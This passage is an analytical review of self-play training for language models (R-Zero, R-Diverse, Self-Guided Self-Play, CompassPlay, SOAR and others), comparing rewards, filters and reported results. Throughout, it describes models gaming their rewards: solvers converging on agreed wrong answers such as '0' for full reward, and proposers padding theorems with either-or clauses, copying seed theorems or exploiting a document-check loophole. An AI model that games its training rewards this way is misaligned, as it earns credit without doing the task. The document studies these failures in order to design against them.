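On the Python task, the solver learned in every run with the filter and collapsed in every run without it, even when its reward came from execution. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse under execution-based reward to programs whose output depends on the order of a set, the display of decimals or side effects. Such a program has no single correct output, so a solver can trace it perfectly and still get no reward. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but less clearly why it lost nearly all its initial ability.

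### Why agreement rewards bad tasks

Suppose 16 attempts at a problem produce the answer 12 nine times, 10 four times, and three other answers once each. Under the agreement reward, each 12 earns 9/16 (0.56), each 10 earns 0.25, and each of the others earns 0.06. GRPO then makes 12 more likely, whether or not it is correct. Once all 16 attempts agree, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so GRPO does nothing to change the model's answer. A model that answered "0" to every problem would earn the highest possible reward.

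On a program with one definite output, careful tracing leads different attempts to the same correct answer, so agreement and correctness partly overlap. A program that crashes has no correct output to agree on, and a stock answer can earn more reward than careful work. Pu and colleagues argue that bad tasks therefore earn high reward and have a large influence on training, because agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks.

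In both agreement runs without the filter, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its real accuracy rose to about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning that its answers agreed with each other almost perfectly but were almost always wrong. With the filter on, the gap stayed small.

Other research shows that agreement can fail even when every question is valid. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward pushes the model towards certainty in its most likely answer, right or wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B being trained on science questions with majority votes. At step 846, the model correctly worked out in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and both answers earned the full reward. In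 *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model answered 64 multiple-choice questions and settled on the same letter for most of them.

These results limit Pu and colleagues' claim that a strict filter is enough for stability. A filter can remove questions with no answer, but the science questions had answers and the model still learned to ignore them. The filtered runs lasted at most 700 steps and used a different model and task, so they don't rule out a later collapse. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of majority voting also fell sharply for three models trained on a standard set of mathematics problems.

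### How a proposer that knew the truth sped up the collapse

On the unfiltered Python task, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed in fewer steps when its proposer's reward used code execution than when it used the proposer's own claims, although giving the proposer access to the real answers could reasonably be expected to make training safer. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

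A proposer checked only against its own claim can earn a reward by stating a false output, because the solver's correct answers then count as failures. A proposer checked against execution gains nothing from a false claim. According to Pu and colleagues, it concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver can most easily agree with itself. The solver's reward still doesn't depend on whether its answers are correct, so the proposer's better information doesn't correct the solver.

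The evidence for this explanation is thin. The explanation conflicts with the claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, and the researchers don't reconcile the two. Both runs also ended near zero, so they differed only in how fast they got there. In the small language, the run whose proposer was checked against execution finished with higher accuracy (0.38 compared with 0.18). The safer conclusion is that a truthful proposer doesn't protect a solver that is rewarded for agreement.

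### Letting some failed tasks through

Pu and colleagues next made the filter imperfect by letting programs that failed it enter the training pool with probability ε. Programs that passed always entered. All of these runs based the solver's reward on agreement and the proposer's reward on the proposer's own claims.

At ε = 5%, the gap between reward and real accuracy on the training problems jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test problems barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%. This failure did not show in a broader average that included other kinds of problem. That average was 0.329 at 40%, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and fell below that value only at 70%. A designer who watched only the broader average would have missed the collapse, whereas the gap on the training problems had already widened at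 5%.

The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on how many proposals are bad as well as on the leak rate, just as the share of false rewards depends on more than a judge's false-alarm rate. With a 5% leak rate, about 5% of admitted tasks are bad if half of all proposals are bad, but about 31% are bad if nine in ten proposals are. In a self-play loop, the share of bad proposals can also grow, since bad tasks in the pool affect what the proposer writes next. Pu and colleagues suggest this feedback is why their system broke down at noise levels that they would expect training on a fixed set of tasks to survive.

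They also tested whether a trained model could tolerate a looser filter, keeping it strict for 150 steps and then allowing a 5% leak. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but at step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. Yet the same leak had done almost no damage when it was present from the start. The difference may be due to chance variation between runs, so 5% shouldn't serve as a safe limit.

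Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals passed the strict filter into the pool, and the solver mostly practised old problems until progress stopped. Loosening the filter didn't help. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the proposer's limited ability to write new problems of suitable difficulty, and suggest periodically adding problems from outside.

### Does the filter matter more than the reward?

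Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than reward design. Their evidence on the Python task is strong for the rewards they tested. With the filter on, switching the solver's reward from execution to agreement lowered performance by four points, and with the filter off, neither reward worked.

Results differed in the small language, which has 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else, and two whole-number variables. MAX(ADD(x, 2), y), for example, gives 7 when x is 5 and y is 3. For given values of x and y, an expression always gives the same whole number, unless it fails, for instance by dividing by zero. Without the filter, the reward determined whether the model collapsed. Solvers whose reward came from execution scored 0.50 and 0.58, close to the untrained model's 0.53, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 0.38 and 0.18.

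Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself acts as a filter because its outputs can't be ambiguous. That is a fair explanation, but it changes the claim. A solver trained on execution needs tasks with one definite answer, which either a filter or the design of the task space can provide. The explicit filter was essential in Python because it allows programs without a definite answer. A solver rewarded for agreement needed the filter even in the unambiguous language.

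The results in the small language are also weaker evidence that the filter improves learning. Each run was tested on 150 problems, so a score of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.04. The filtered runs scored 0.60 to 0.63, which is only modestly above the untrained model and hard to distinguish from the unfiltered run's 0.58.

Of the study's seven runs, the two that combined the filter with an agreement reward learned the Python task almost as well as the run in which every reward came from execution. The results therefore don't support the description in Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improving systems, which says the study shows that collapse is the default when either the filter or the reward's link to reality fails.

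Those two runs didn't use Python to check the solver's answers, but the filter still executed each program, which guaranteed that the problem had a right answer. The filter therefore works only where a program can check that a task has a definite answer. It can't be used on the mathematics problems that R-Zero generates, because they are written in ordinary language and can't be run twice.

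## R-Zero and its successors: how the proposed problems change over training

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has no program to supply the right answers, so it takes them from the solver, which answers each question ten times. The most frequent answer becomes the label. If about half the answers agree, the system treats the question as suitably hard. Two other groups have since rerun R-Zero for more rounds, and both found that its questions lose variety early and that the usual measures of repetition do not show this.

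### One round of R-Zero

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same language model, one as proposer and one as solver. In each round, the proposer first learns through GRPO to write questions that earn a high reward, while the solver stays fixed. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. A filter keeps only the questions whose most common answer appeared three to seven times. The solver then trains on these questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

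The designers provide no example problems. Their prompt asks for a new competition problem, from any field of mathematics, that "fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve".

Let s be the share of the ten answers that agree with the most frequent one. The proposer's reward starts at 2 × min(s, 1 − s), which is 1, the maximum, if five answers agree and 0.2 if nine agree. R-Zero then subtracts a penalty for repetition. It groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a score that measures how many word sequences two texts share, and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in that group. In a batch of 100 with 20 near-copies, each copy loses 0.2, so a copy with s = 0.5 earns 0.8.

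### Questions that have no answer

The argument for even splits relies on an earlier result that the distance between the solver's behaviour and the best possible behaviour is at least proportional to learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. But R-Zero has no measure of p, so it uses s, which measures agreement among the solver's answers. Those answers can agree even when they are wrong or the question has no right answer.

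Some published questions set conditions that no number can meet. *R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) lists sample questions from five rounds of self-play to illustrate how they become harder. One from the first round asks for the smallest positive integer n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors and twice any whole number is even. One from the fifth round calls n "super-divisible" if φ(n) mod d is a prime number for every divisor d of n, where φ(n) counts the numbers up to n that share no factor with it. No number is super-divisible, because 1 divides every n and dividing by 1 always leaves a remainder of 0, which isn't prime.

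The solver will still answer such a question, and if five of its ten answers agree, the proposer earns the top reward and the solver learns to give that answer. Huang and colleagues argue that their filter also removes badly posed questions, since very low agreement often indicates one. It does remove those on which the solver's answers vary widely, but not those on which the solver gives the same wrong answer about half the time.

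### Labels get worse as questions get harder

Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. R-Zero's own labels matched those answers for 79% of the first round's questions, 69% of the second's and 63% of the third's. The questions also became harder. The solver from round one answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly and 47% of the third's.

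Label accuracy declines because the reward favours the questions on which majority votes are least reliable. When a label is wrong, training also pushes the solver away from any correct answers it gave. Chengsong Huang, the lead researcher, acknowledged to VentureBeat that the decline is a fundamental problem for self-evolving systems.

A second check, with Google's Gemini as the reference, gave lower figures for the same rounds. The table shows them beside the solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks, which was 42.58 before training. The last two columns come from a version in which one model played both roles:

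| Round | Two models: score | Two models: labels right | One model: score | One model: labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

The two checks differ by 8 to 14 percentage points, so the accuracy levels are uncertain. Both also use a language model's answer as the correct one, even when the question has no correct answer. Accuracy falls steeply in both checks. Huang and colleagues suspect that a single model in both roles becomes overconfident about its own questions.

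### Most of the gain comes in the first round

The two-model version gained 6.49 points in three rounds, 5.48 of them in the first. Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. With an untrained proposer, the solver reached 44.36, 3.7 points lower than after one normal round. It reached 45.76 without the repetition penalty and 47.35 without the filter. Removing the filter also lowered scores on benchmarks outside mathematics by about six points. A model that went through R-Zero and then trained on human-labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than one that trained only on the labelled problems.

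Scores then fell in every size of model that Huang and colleagues ran for four rounds. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, and the one with 4 billion peaked after the third. They argue that wrong labels can't be the only cause, because the decline doesn't start at the same label accuracy in every model. The small model got worse in round two, when 53% of its labels were right, while the larger one was still improving in round three with 49%. Wrong labels could still be the only cause, though, since a small model may tolerate fewer errors. Yu and colleagues describe a similar plateau in two mathematics models that trained repeatedly on their own labels. The larger model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds and then improved little or fell, which they attribute to accumulating label errors.

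Huang and colleagues suggest the other cause may be a loss of variety, as happens when models train only on their own output. Their repetition penalty was meant to prevent this.

### How repetition rose while its penalty fell

Li and colleagues tracked R-Zero's questions over several rounds and found that they increasingly resembled those of earlier rounds. Questions within each round also increasingly required the same reasoning. Yet the repetition penalty fell steadily, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied. Li and colleagues attribute this to two flaws in the penalty.

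R-Zero's repetition penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer can fill a batch with different questions and write much the same batch in the next round without being penalized. The uncertainty reward should discourage this if the solver has learned the old questions, so the questions that return are probably those it still answers inconsistently.

The second flaw is that BLEU compares wording. Suppose one problem asks how many rabbits are on a farm where the chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs in total. Another asks how many cars are in a car park where the cars and motorcycles total 35 vehicles and 94 wheels. The two texts share few phrases, but both reduce to x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94, and the answer to both is 12.

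### R-Diverse: a memory and a comparison of methods

Li and colleagues' repair, R-Diverse, addresses both flaws. To compare reasoning, a separate coding model turns each question into a short Python function meant to solve it. The function replaces names such as "rabbits" with x and y and moves the numbers out of the main code, so the farm and car park questions become nearly the same program. An encoder then converts each program into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how alike the methods are. The program doesn't have to be correct, as long as it roughly preserves the steps.

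To discourage recycling, the system stores the lists for earlier questions that passed the filter. Each new question incurs a penalty of

0.5 × max(0, m − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, a − 0.25),

where m is its similarity to the closest stored question and a is its average similarity to all of them. With m = 0.9 and a = 0.45, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. R-Diverse uses the undoubled reward, so an evenly split question would keep 0.2 of its 0.5, before the penalty for repetition within the batch. A completely new question on which nine of ten answers agree would earn 0.1. The designer is therefore still trading novelty against difficulty, and a familiar question can win. In addition, 30% of the solver's training questions come from earlier rounds, so that it doesn't forget them.

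After five rounds of R-Diverse, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 52.59 on the seven mathematics benchmarks, up from 42.58 before training. R-Zero's best result with that model was 49.07, after three rounds. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.18 to 56.46, compared with 54.69 for R-Zero. The methods differed more in how scores changed with continued training. R-Diverse's average rose in every round, but by round five R-Zero's had fallen back to 42.9 for the smaller model, almost its starting point, and to 53.1 for the larger one.

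After three rounds, R-Diverse scored 50.68, 1.6 points above R-Zero, but this lead is less secure because some of the benchmarks are very noisy. On the 2025 AIME, a short competition exam, the R-Diverse model scored 2.19 after round two and 16.04 after round four, a change large enough to move the seven-benchmark average by two points. Chance is much less likely to explain the ten-point gap after round five.

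Removing the memory entirely lowered performance by 2.97 points, and returning to comparisons of wording lowered it by 2.09. The memory therefore mattered slightly more, although the 2.97 points include the effect of replaying old questions.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each new question duplicated any of its three closest earlier questions. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% with R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% with R-Diverse. These shares are high partly because Li and colleagues told GPT-4o to count any two questions that use the same core technique as duplicates, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The number of earlier questions also grows with each round, which makes a close match more likely and may explain part of the rise with R-Zero. The share fell with R-Diverse despite this growth.

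The memory penalizes only questions that resemble ones the proposer has already written. A question about super-divisible numbers is unlike those, so the penalty does not discourage it, even though it has no answer.

### Blocking random words

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) restricts the proposer's vocabulary instead of changing its reward. For each batch, the system bans a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's tokens (words or pieces of words), except those that the required format needs. Suppose the proposer has learned that questions beginning "Find the smallest positive integer" earn high rewards. In a batch where "smallest" is banned, it has to use another phrase or ask something else. Because the ban changes with every batch, it can't settle on one substitute.

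Dineen and colleagues found that plain R-Zero lost most of its variety between the first and second rounds, and that measures of wording didn't reveal it. These are the solver's average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds:

| Model | Untrained | No ban | 15% banned | 25% banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| 8 billion parameters | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

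Going by the published standard errors, the larger model's gain of 4.4 points is about two and a half times what chance would typically produce, and the smaller model's gain of 1.0 is within the range of chance. The heavier ban hurt the smaller model, which probably had fewer ways to express the same idea. Dineen and colleagues also tried a simpler way to add variety, raising the proposer's sampling temperature, which makes its word choices more random. At 1.5 or above, the proposer could no longer fill a batch with valid questions and answers.

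The column without a ban also complicates Li and colleagues' account. They found that after five rounds of R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model had returned to its starting score but the 8-billion-parameter model had not. Here the smaller model was still eight points above its starting score, while the larger one had gained almost nothing. The two studies used different benchmarks and different training labels. Dineen and colleagues trained the solver to match the proposer's own answer to each question instead of the majority vote. Both groups found that the proposer's questions narrow early, but how much this hurts the solver's scores seems to depend on such details.

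### Search Self-play: starting from the answer

Another way to avoid unreliable labels is to fix the answer first. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions using a search engine that covers a copy of Wikipedia. The designers supply a set of answers from public datasets, such as "Dr. Will Boyd". The proposer searches for facts about an answer and writes a question that leads to it. The solver searches for the answer, and another language model checks whether the solver's answer matches the supplied one.

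The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so a question nobody can answer would get the highest reward. Lu and colleagues first included answerability in the proposer's training objective, but this was inefficient, so they made it a filter on the questions instead. Before a question reaches the solver, the same model must answer it correctly from the documents the proposer found, without searching. Simple rules also reject questions that contain their own answer and questions the proposer wrote without searching.

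The filter had a loophole. A proposer that has read five biographies can ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which is easy with those five documents and hopeless with the whole of Wikipedia. Lu and colleagues therefore mix in unrelated documents from other questions, so that the earliest-born person in the pile may be someone else. The best number was four:

| Version | Simple questions | Questions that need several steps |
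|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No document check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with the proposer's documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with four unrelated documents added | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with seven unrelated documents added | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, training achieved almost nothing. With seven extra documents, the verifying model became confused, and the benefit shrank.

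Training the proposer also improved the solver's results. When Lu and colleagues trained only the solver, it soon succeeded on about 90% of the fixed proposer's questions, and its scores on two separate benchmarks rose and then fell. Its final average over all seven benchmarks was 44.2, compared with 49.5 when the proposer was trained too and 41.5 before training. The designers' list of answers also gives them a control that R-Zero lacks. As long as the answers vary, the proposer has to write about different people and things, though it can still ask the same kind of question about each.

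### When training made the problems more varied

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite result. Its system also uses majority votes as labels for mathematics, with four attempts per problem, and a single model both proposes and solves the problems. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the attempts agree, and 0 otherwise. The proposer's only input is a prompt that names a narrow topic, such as three-digit arithmetic or algebra word problems. Over 100 training steps, the model's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations.

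For comparison, Chen and colleagues had the untrained model write 6,400 arithmetic problems in advance, 16 at a time, with instructions to cover everything from easy to hard. These problems were clearly less varied than the ones the proposer wrote during the run, and the solver learned less from them. Chen and colleagues suspect that models struggle to follow an instruction such as "generate diverse problems" and benefit from a reward that depends on what the solver can do.

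Their own results suggest a smaller role for that reward. When the proposer received no training of its own, accuracy was 93.4% on multiplication and 56.3% on linear equations, only slightly below the full system. That proposer still wrote its problems during the run. The set written in advance differed in several ways, including being generated 16 problems per request, so it isn't clear which difference reduced its variety.

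Training length does not obviously explain the conflict with R-Diverse. In Li and colleagues' settings, five rounds contain 25 steps of proposer training and 75 of solver training. Chen and colleagues' runs had 100 steps, with the proposer training on every fifth. But Chen and colleagues report the best score reached at any point in each run, so a late decline like R-Zero's would not appear in their results.

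The two groups also used different baselines. Chen and colleagues compared problems from a live run with a list written beforehand, while Li and colleagues compared each round with earlier rounds. Both findings can be true of the same system, because a proposer could beat a prewritten list in its first steps and still repeat itself later.

The subject also affects how a proposer can add variety. Three-digit arithmetic offers few techniques, but a proposer can combine more operations. By step 20, the arithmetic proposer had moved from 563 + 247 − 189 to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. In competition mathematics, a question can look new but have a familiar solution, which only a measure of the solution would reveal. Even the arithmetic example hints at R-Zero's trouble with labels. The second expression equals about 235.69, but the solver dropped the fraction and answered 235. Attempts can disagree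 because of rounding as well as arithmetic, and the proposer earns the same reward for either kind of disagreement.

Chen and colleagues judged variety from a plot that compresses many features of each problem into a few dimensions. The plot can show that one collection is more spread out than another, but not whether the spread comes from wording, numbers or method. R-Zero's falling penalty had the same weakness, and only a comparison of solution methods across rounds revealed the repetition.

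## Self-Guided Self-Play and CompassPlay: tying proposals to chosen targets

R-Zero's reward depended mainly on how the solver's answers split, so it favoured no subject over any other. Several systems from 2026 add targets. Some put a target in the proposer's prompt, while others keep the targets hidden and reward a proposal for how practising it affects the solver.

### Practice theorems for 3,323 targets

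Bailey and colleagues call their method Self-Guided Self-Play. Its targets are 3,323 Lean theorems, which range from school to undergraduate mathematics. The solver, the proposer and a third model, the guide, all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters that writes Lean proofs. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the proposer reads the target and writes one related theorem that should be easier.
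2. The solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times, and the Lean compiler checks the proofs.
3. The guide compares each new theorem with its target and scores it for relevance and clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, except those of theorems it proves more than half the time. The proposer trains on its own reward, and the guide stays the same.

The proposer's reward is R_solve × R_guide. If the solver proves a theorem in a share s of its attempts, R_solve is 1 − s, much like Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. R_solve is instead 0 if s is 0 or among the highest 30% of that round. Lean never accepts a proof of a false theorem, so a false theorem always has s = 0 and gets no reward, a protection that R-Zero's majority votes did not offer.

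The guide gives each theorem a relevance score from 0 to 5, a complexity score for its conclusion from 0 to 4, and a redundancy score of 1 if it has unnecessary premises. Then

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

or zero if complexity is 3 or 4. Suppose a theorem has a relevance of 4, a single simple conclusion and no unnecessary premises, and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts. Its reward is 0.75 × (4 + 2 + 1) = 5.25. A theorem that concludes "A or B or C or D", with four unrelated clauses, earns nothing, however relevant or difficult it is.

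The formula penalises clutter more heavily than irrelevance. A clean theorem unrelated to its target can still score 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, half the maximum.

### A rubric written from observed flaws

Bailey and colleagues based this rubric on flaws they noticed in the problems from their long test run, and they say that the details of the guide's prompt greatly affect what the proposer writes.

Without the guide, the share of either-or conclusions rose above 80%, compared with fewer than 10% among the targets, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. This is likely because a proof of "A or B" has to establish only one of the two. The proposer can therefore keep adding clauses, which makes a theorem harder to read and prove without adding useful mathematics.

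With the guide, both measures stayed close to the targets' own values. That is weak evidence of general quality, because the rubric has a rule against such conclusions but would have none for a flaw that never appeared in the test run. For example, the rubric does not mention theorems whose premises contradict each other. Such theorems can always be proved in Lean, since anything follows from a contradiction.

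### What the targets and the guide each added

The researchers measured the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once. To estimate where this share would level off, they fitted a curve to it:

R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the number of outputs the models have generated, R₀ is the starting share, C_mid is the midpoint of the curve, B controls how quickly it rises and A is the ceiling. The ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The method also passed the ordinary method's projected ceiling within 80 rounds, and this result doesn't depend on extrapolating its own curve.

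Most of the improvement came from showing the proposer its targets:

- With the target in the prompt and the guide, the projected ceiling was 67.1%.
- With the target but no guide, it was 65.5%.
- With the target but an untrained proposer and no guide, results were worse than with a trained proposer but better than ordinary training. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem that this proposer wrote.
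- With neither the target nor the guide, results were no better than ordinary training, even though the proposer wrote plenty of difficult theorems that the solver could prove.

The guide's contribution is therefore about 1.6 points. When the researchers refitted the main curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied by 1.1 points, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The 1.1 points don't include variation between separate training runs, and the researchers report no repeated runs.

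After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the small model had an advantage, because it had trained on the targets and generated 6.3 million outputs, or about 1,900 per target, while the large model had four attempts per theorem and no training on them. The result shows that a long run can get more out of a small model, but not that the small model is better at proving unfamiliar theorems.

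A stronger sign of progress is that Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary training never proved in 4 million outputs. However, Self-Guided Self-Play used twice as many outputs.

The solver's training method also mattered. With a method similar to GRPO, the solver's answers quickly lost variety. It then proved most theorems on every attempt or on none, so the proposer received almost no reward and didn't learn. The final results were essentially the same as with no proposer.

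### Other ways of putting a target in the prompt

*GASP* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming. Its targets, called goalposts, are real coding questions that a model still fails after ordinary training. The proposer writes an easier version of a goalpost, then a harder version of the easy one, to gradually close the gap. This raised the share of problems solved at least once in 20 attempts by 2.5% over self-play without goalposts. *GASP* argues that difficult problems are not always informative, which agrees with Bailey and colleagues' result for proposers that saw no target.

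*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) is the extreme case, training a separate solver for each hard programming problem, so that each solver has a single target. One target is to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor it can share with K − 1 others. For the list 6, 4, 12, 9 and K = 2, the answers are 6, 4, 6 and 3. The proposer wrote simpler problems that build up to this, such as finding the largest number that divides at least K entries, which is 6 in this example.

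The method needs only the text of the target and a Python interpreter. When the system could not check answers to the target, practice raised the share of correct answers among eight submissions by 35 percentage points. But the tests covered only problems that the untrained model had solved at least once in 512 attempts, and the gains disappeared when the model's initial chance of a correct answer was close to zero.

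### CompassPlay: rewarding the direction of learning

*CompassPlay* replaces the relevance score, which is an opinion about whether practice will help, with a calculation based on gradients. The gradient for a problem shows, for each adjustable number in the model, how the model's error on that problem would change if the number changed slightly. Training moves the model against the gradient, which reduces the error, so if two problems have similar gradients, practising one should also reduce the error on the other.

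Let g be the solver's gradient on a proposed task with a verified solution, and g_ref its average gradient on a set of reference problems with known solutions. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

r = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Suppose the solver had only two adjustable numbers and g_ref were (3, 4), which has length 5. These are the scores of three tasks that the solver completes equally often:

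| Task's gradient | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| (10, 0) | 30 | 0.60 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |

A difficulty reward would treat the three tasks alike. For a small training step of size η, the error on the reference problems falls by about η times the dot product, so the second task would help most in a single step. But much of its advantage comes from the length of its gradient, which a proposer could increase without finding better-aligned tasks, so the designers chose the cosine. In a comparison with one run of each, the cosine finished 2.3 points ahead on coding and 3.0 ahead on mathematics.

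The main experiment used Absolute Zero's coding problems with the same model for both roles. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which the proposer never saw. The solver practised only coding. Tasks that it always or never solved received a fixed penalty, as under the difficulty reward. These are the average accuracies over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

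| Proposer's reward | Three coding benchmarks | Five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| Cosine | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

The cosine reward gained 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, and it was ahead on all eight benchmarks. Estimated from the variation between runs, the coding gain is about 3.5 times its standard error and the mathematics gain about 1.5 times, so the evidence is weaker for mathematics, the subject the reference problems came from.

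Calculating gradients also takes time. A full run with the cosine reward used 95 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. After about 70 GPU-hours each, the cosine reward led by only 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. After 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward led on both.

### Copying the seed

*CompassPlay* also includes a theorem-proving experiment with the same 3,323 targets and starting model that Bailey and colleagues used. The proposer reads a target that the solver has already proved, called the seed, and writes a new theorem. The experiment has no outside reference solutions, so the reference gradient comes from the solver's own proof of the seed.

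This encouraged copying, because a renamed copy of the seed has almost the same proof, so its gradient points in almost the same direction. By round 75, 96% of the proposals that qualified for a reward were near copies. At round 39, 77.5% were identical to their seeds after the researchers standardised names and spacing. Under the difficulty reward, near copies fell below 1% by round 40.

The fix was to multiply the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct symbols and words that the two theorems share, divided by the number that appear in either. If they share 18 out of 20, J is 0.9 and the reward is a tenth of the cosine. With this change, the share of near copies stayed below 0.5%. The novelty factor could not replace alignment, since a proposer rewarded only with 1 − J did worse than one with the difficulty reward.

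With both factors, the solver had proved 2,031 targets after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 after only 93 rounds, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. Progress was slow late in the run, so a lead of a few theorems amounted to many rounds. But each method was run only once in the theorem-proving experiments, and a gap of 21 theorems could easily be chance.

Bailey and colleagues' system gives a proposer much less reason to copy, because it shows the proposer only targets that the solver has never proved. A copy would usually have a success rate of zero and earn no reward.

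### SOAR: measuring the gain directly

The cosine only predicts what a small amount of practice would do. SOAR, described in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026), trains a copy of the solver and measures the result. The proposer writes groups of questions with answers. A copy of the solver practises each group for a few steps and then attempts a sample of hard mathematics problems. The proposer is never shown these problems, and its reward is the change in the solver's score. If practice on some group helps enough over several steps, the improved copy becomes the new solver.

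The solver was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and the hard problems were ones it had failed in all of 128 attempts. Training on these alone soon stalled. Adding the questions that had produced improved solvers raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by 9.3 percentage points on one collection and 4.2 on another, to about 2 and 1.5 times the share without them. The untrained model solved roughly 8% of the first collection in 32 fresh attempts, so the problems weren't completely out of reach.

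Sundaram and colleagues also trained proposers with a learnability reward. These proposers lost about 70% of the untrained model's variety, and the effect on the solver differed greatly between runs. Proposers rewarded for the solver's gain kept their variety and gave more consistent results.

Their most surprising finding was that only 33% of the questions that led to an improved solver came with a correct answer, though 63% were well posed. The learnability-trained proposers supplied correct answers 55% of the time, yet their questions helped less. In the talk *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, Sundaram showed one of the ill-posed questions, asking for the value of x in "f(x) = (x² + 1) / (x − 1)" and giving the answer as 2, although the value of f(x) is unspecified.

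Pu and colleagues found that badly defined tasks destroyed a coding solver, so the two results seem to conflict. A difference in design may explain this. SOAR keeps a trained copy only if its score on real problems with known answers improves, so damage from bad tasks doesn't accumulate. Pu and colleagues' loop had no such test.

SOAR requires a lot of computation because every reward depends on several short training runs. *CompassPlay* includes a reconstruction of SOAR, which had no public code. Each step took 16 training runs and produced only two to four different reward values for 256 proposed tasks, so most tasks shared their score with many others. Twenty steps used 109 GPU-hours and left the solver below its starting accuracy on both coding and mathematics. This was a single run with five changes from the original recipe, and it applied SOAR to general coding practice instead of problems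 on which a model was stuck, so it is better evidence of how much computation SOAR needs than of how well it works in its original setting. Sundaram and colleagues also name computation as the method's main limitation, but report that using extra computation for direct training did not produce the same gains.

### A theory of how the set of proved theorems grows

Chen and Li study mathematically what self-play can achieve without any targets. They treat theorems as points in a graph and connect two theorems if every prover of the kind being trained is about as likely to prove one as the other. In each round, the proposer moves at random from known theorems to neighbouring ones, the system discards those that the solver is unlikely to prove, and the solver trains on the rest.

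Their main result is that the number of provable theorems can grow exponentially if the graph is well connected. More precisely, for any finite set of theorems, at least a share 1/κ of its connections must lead outside the set. If training leaves a share ε of theorems unlearned, the guaranteed number after t rounds is proportional to

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t).

If at least half the connections always lead outside, κ is 2. With ε = 0.05, the guaranteed minimum then grows by about 18% per round. But if theorems formed a single endless line, a row of 100 would have only two connections leading out of it, so the condition would fail and the reachable set could grow by at most two theorems per round. No one knows whether the graph of real mathematics meets the condition. The result also assumes that there are infinitely many theorems and that training reliably teaches the solver the kind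 of theorem it practises.

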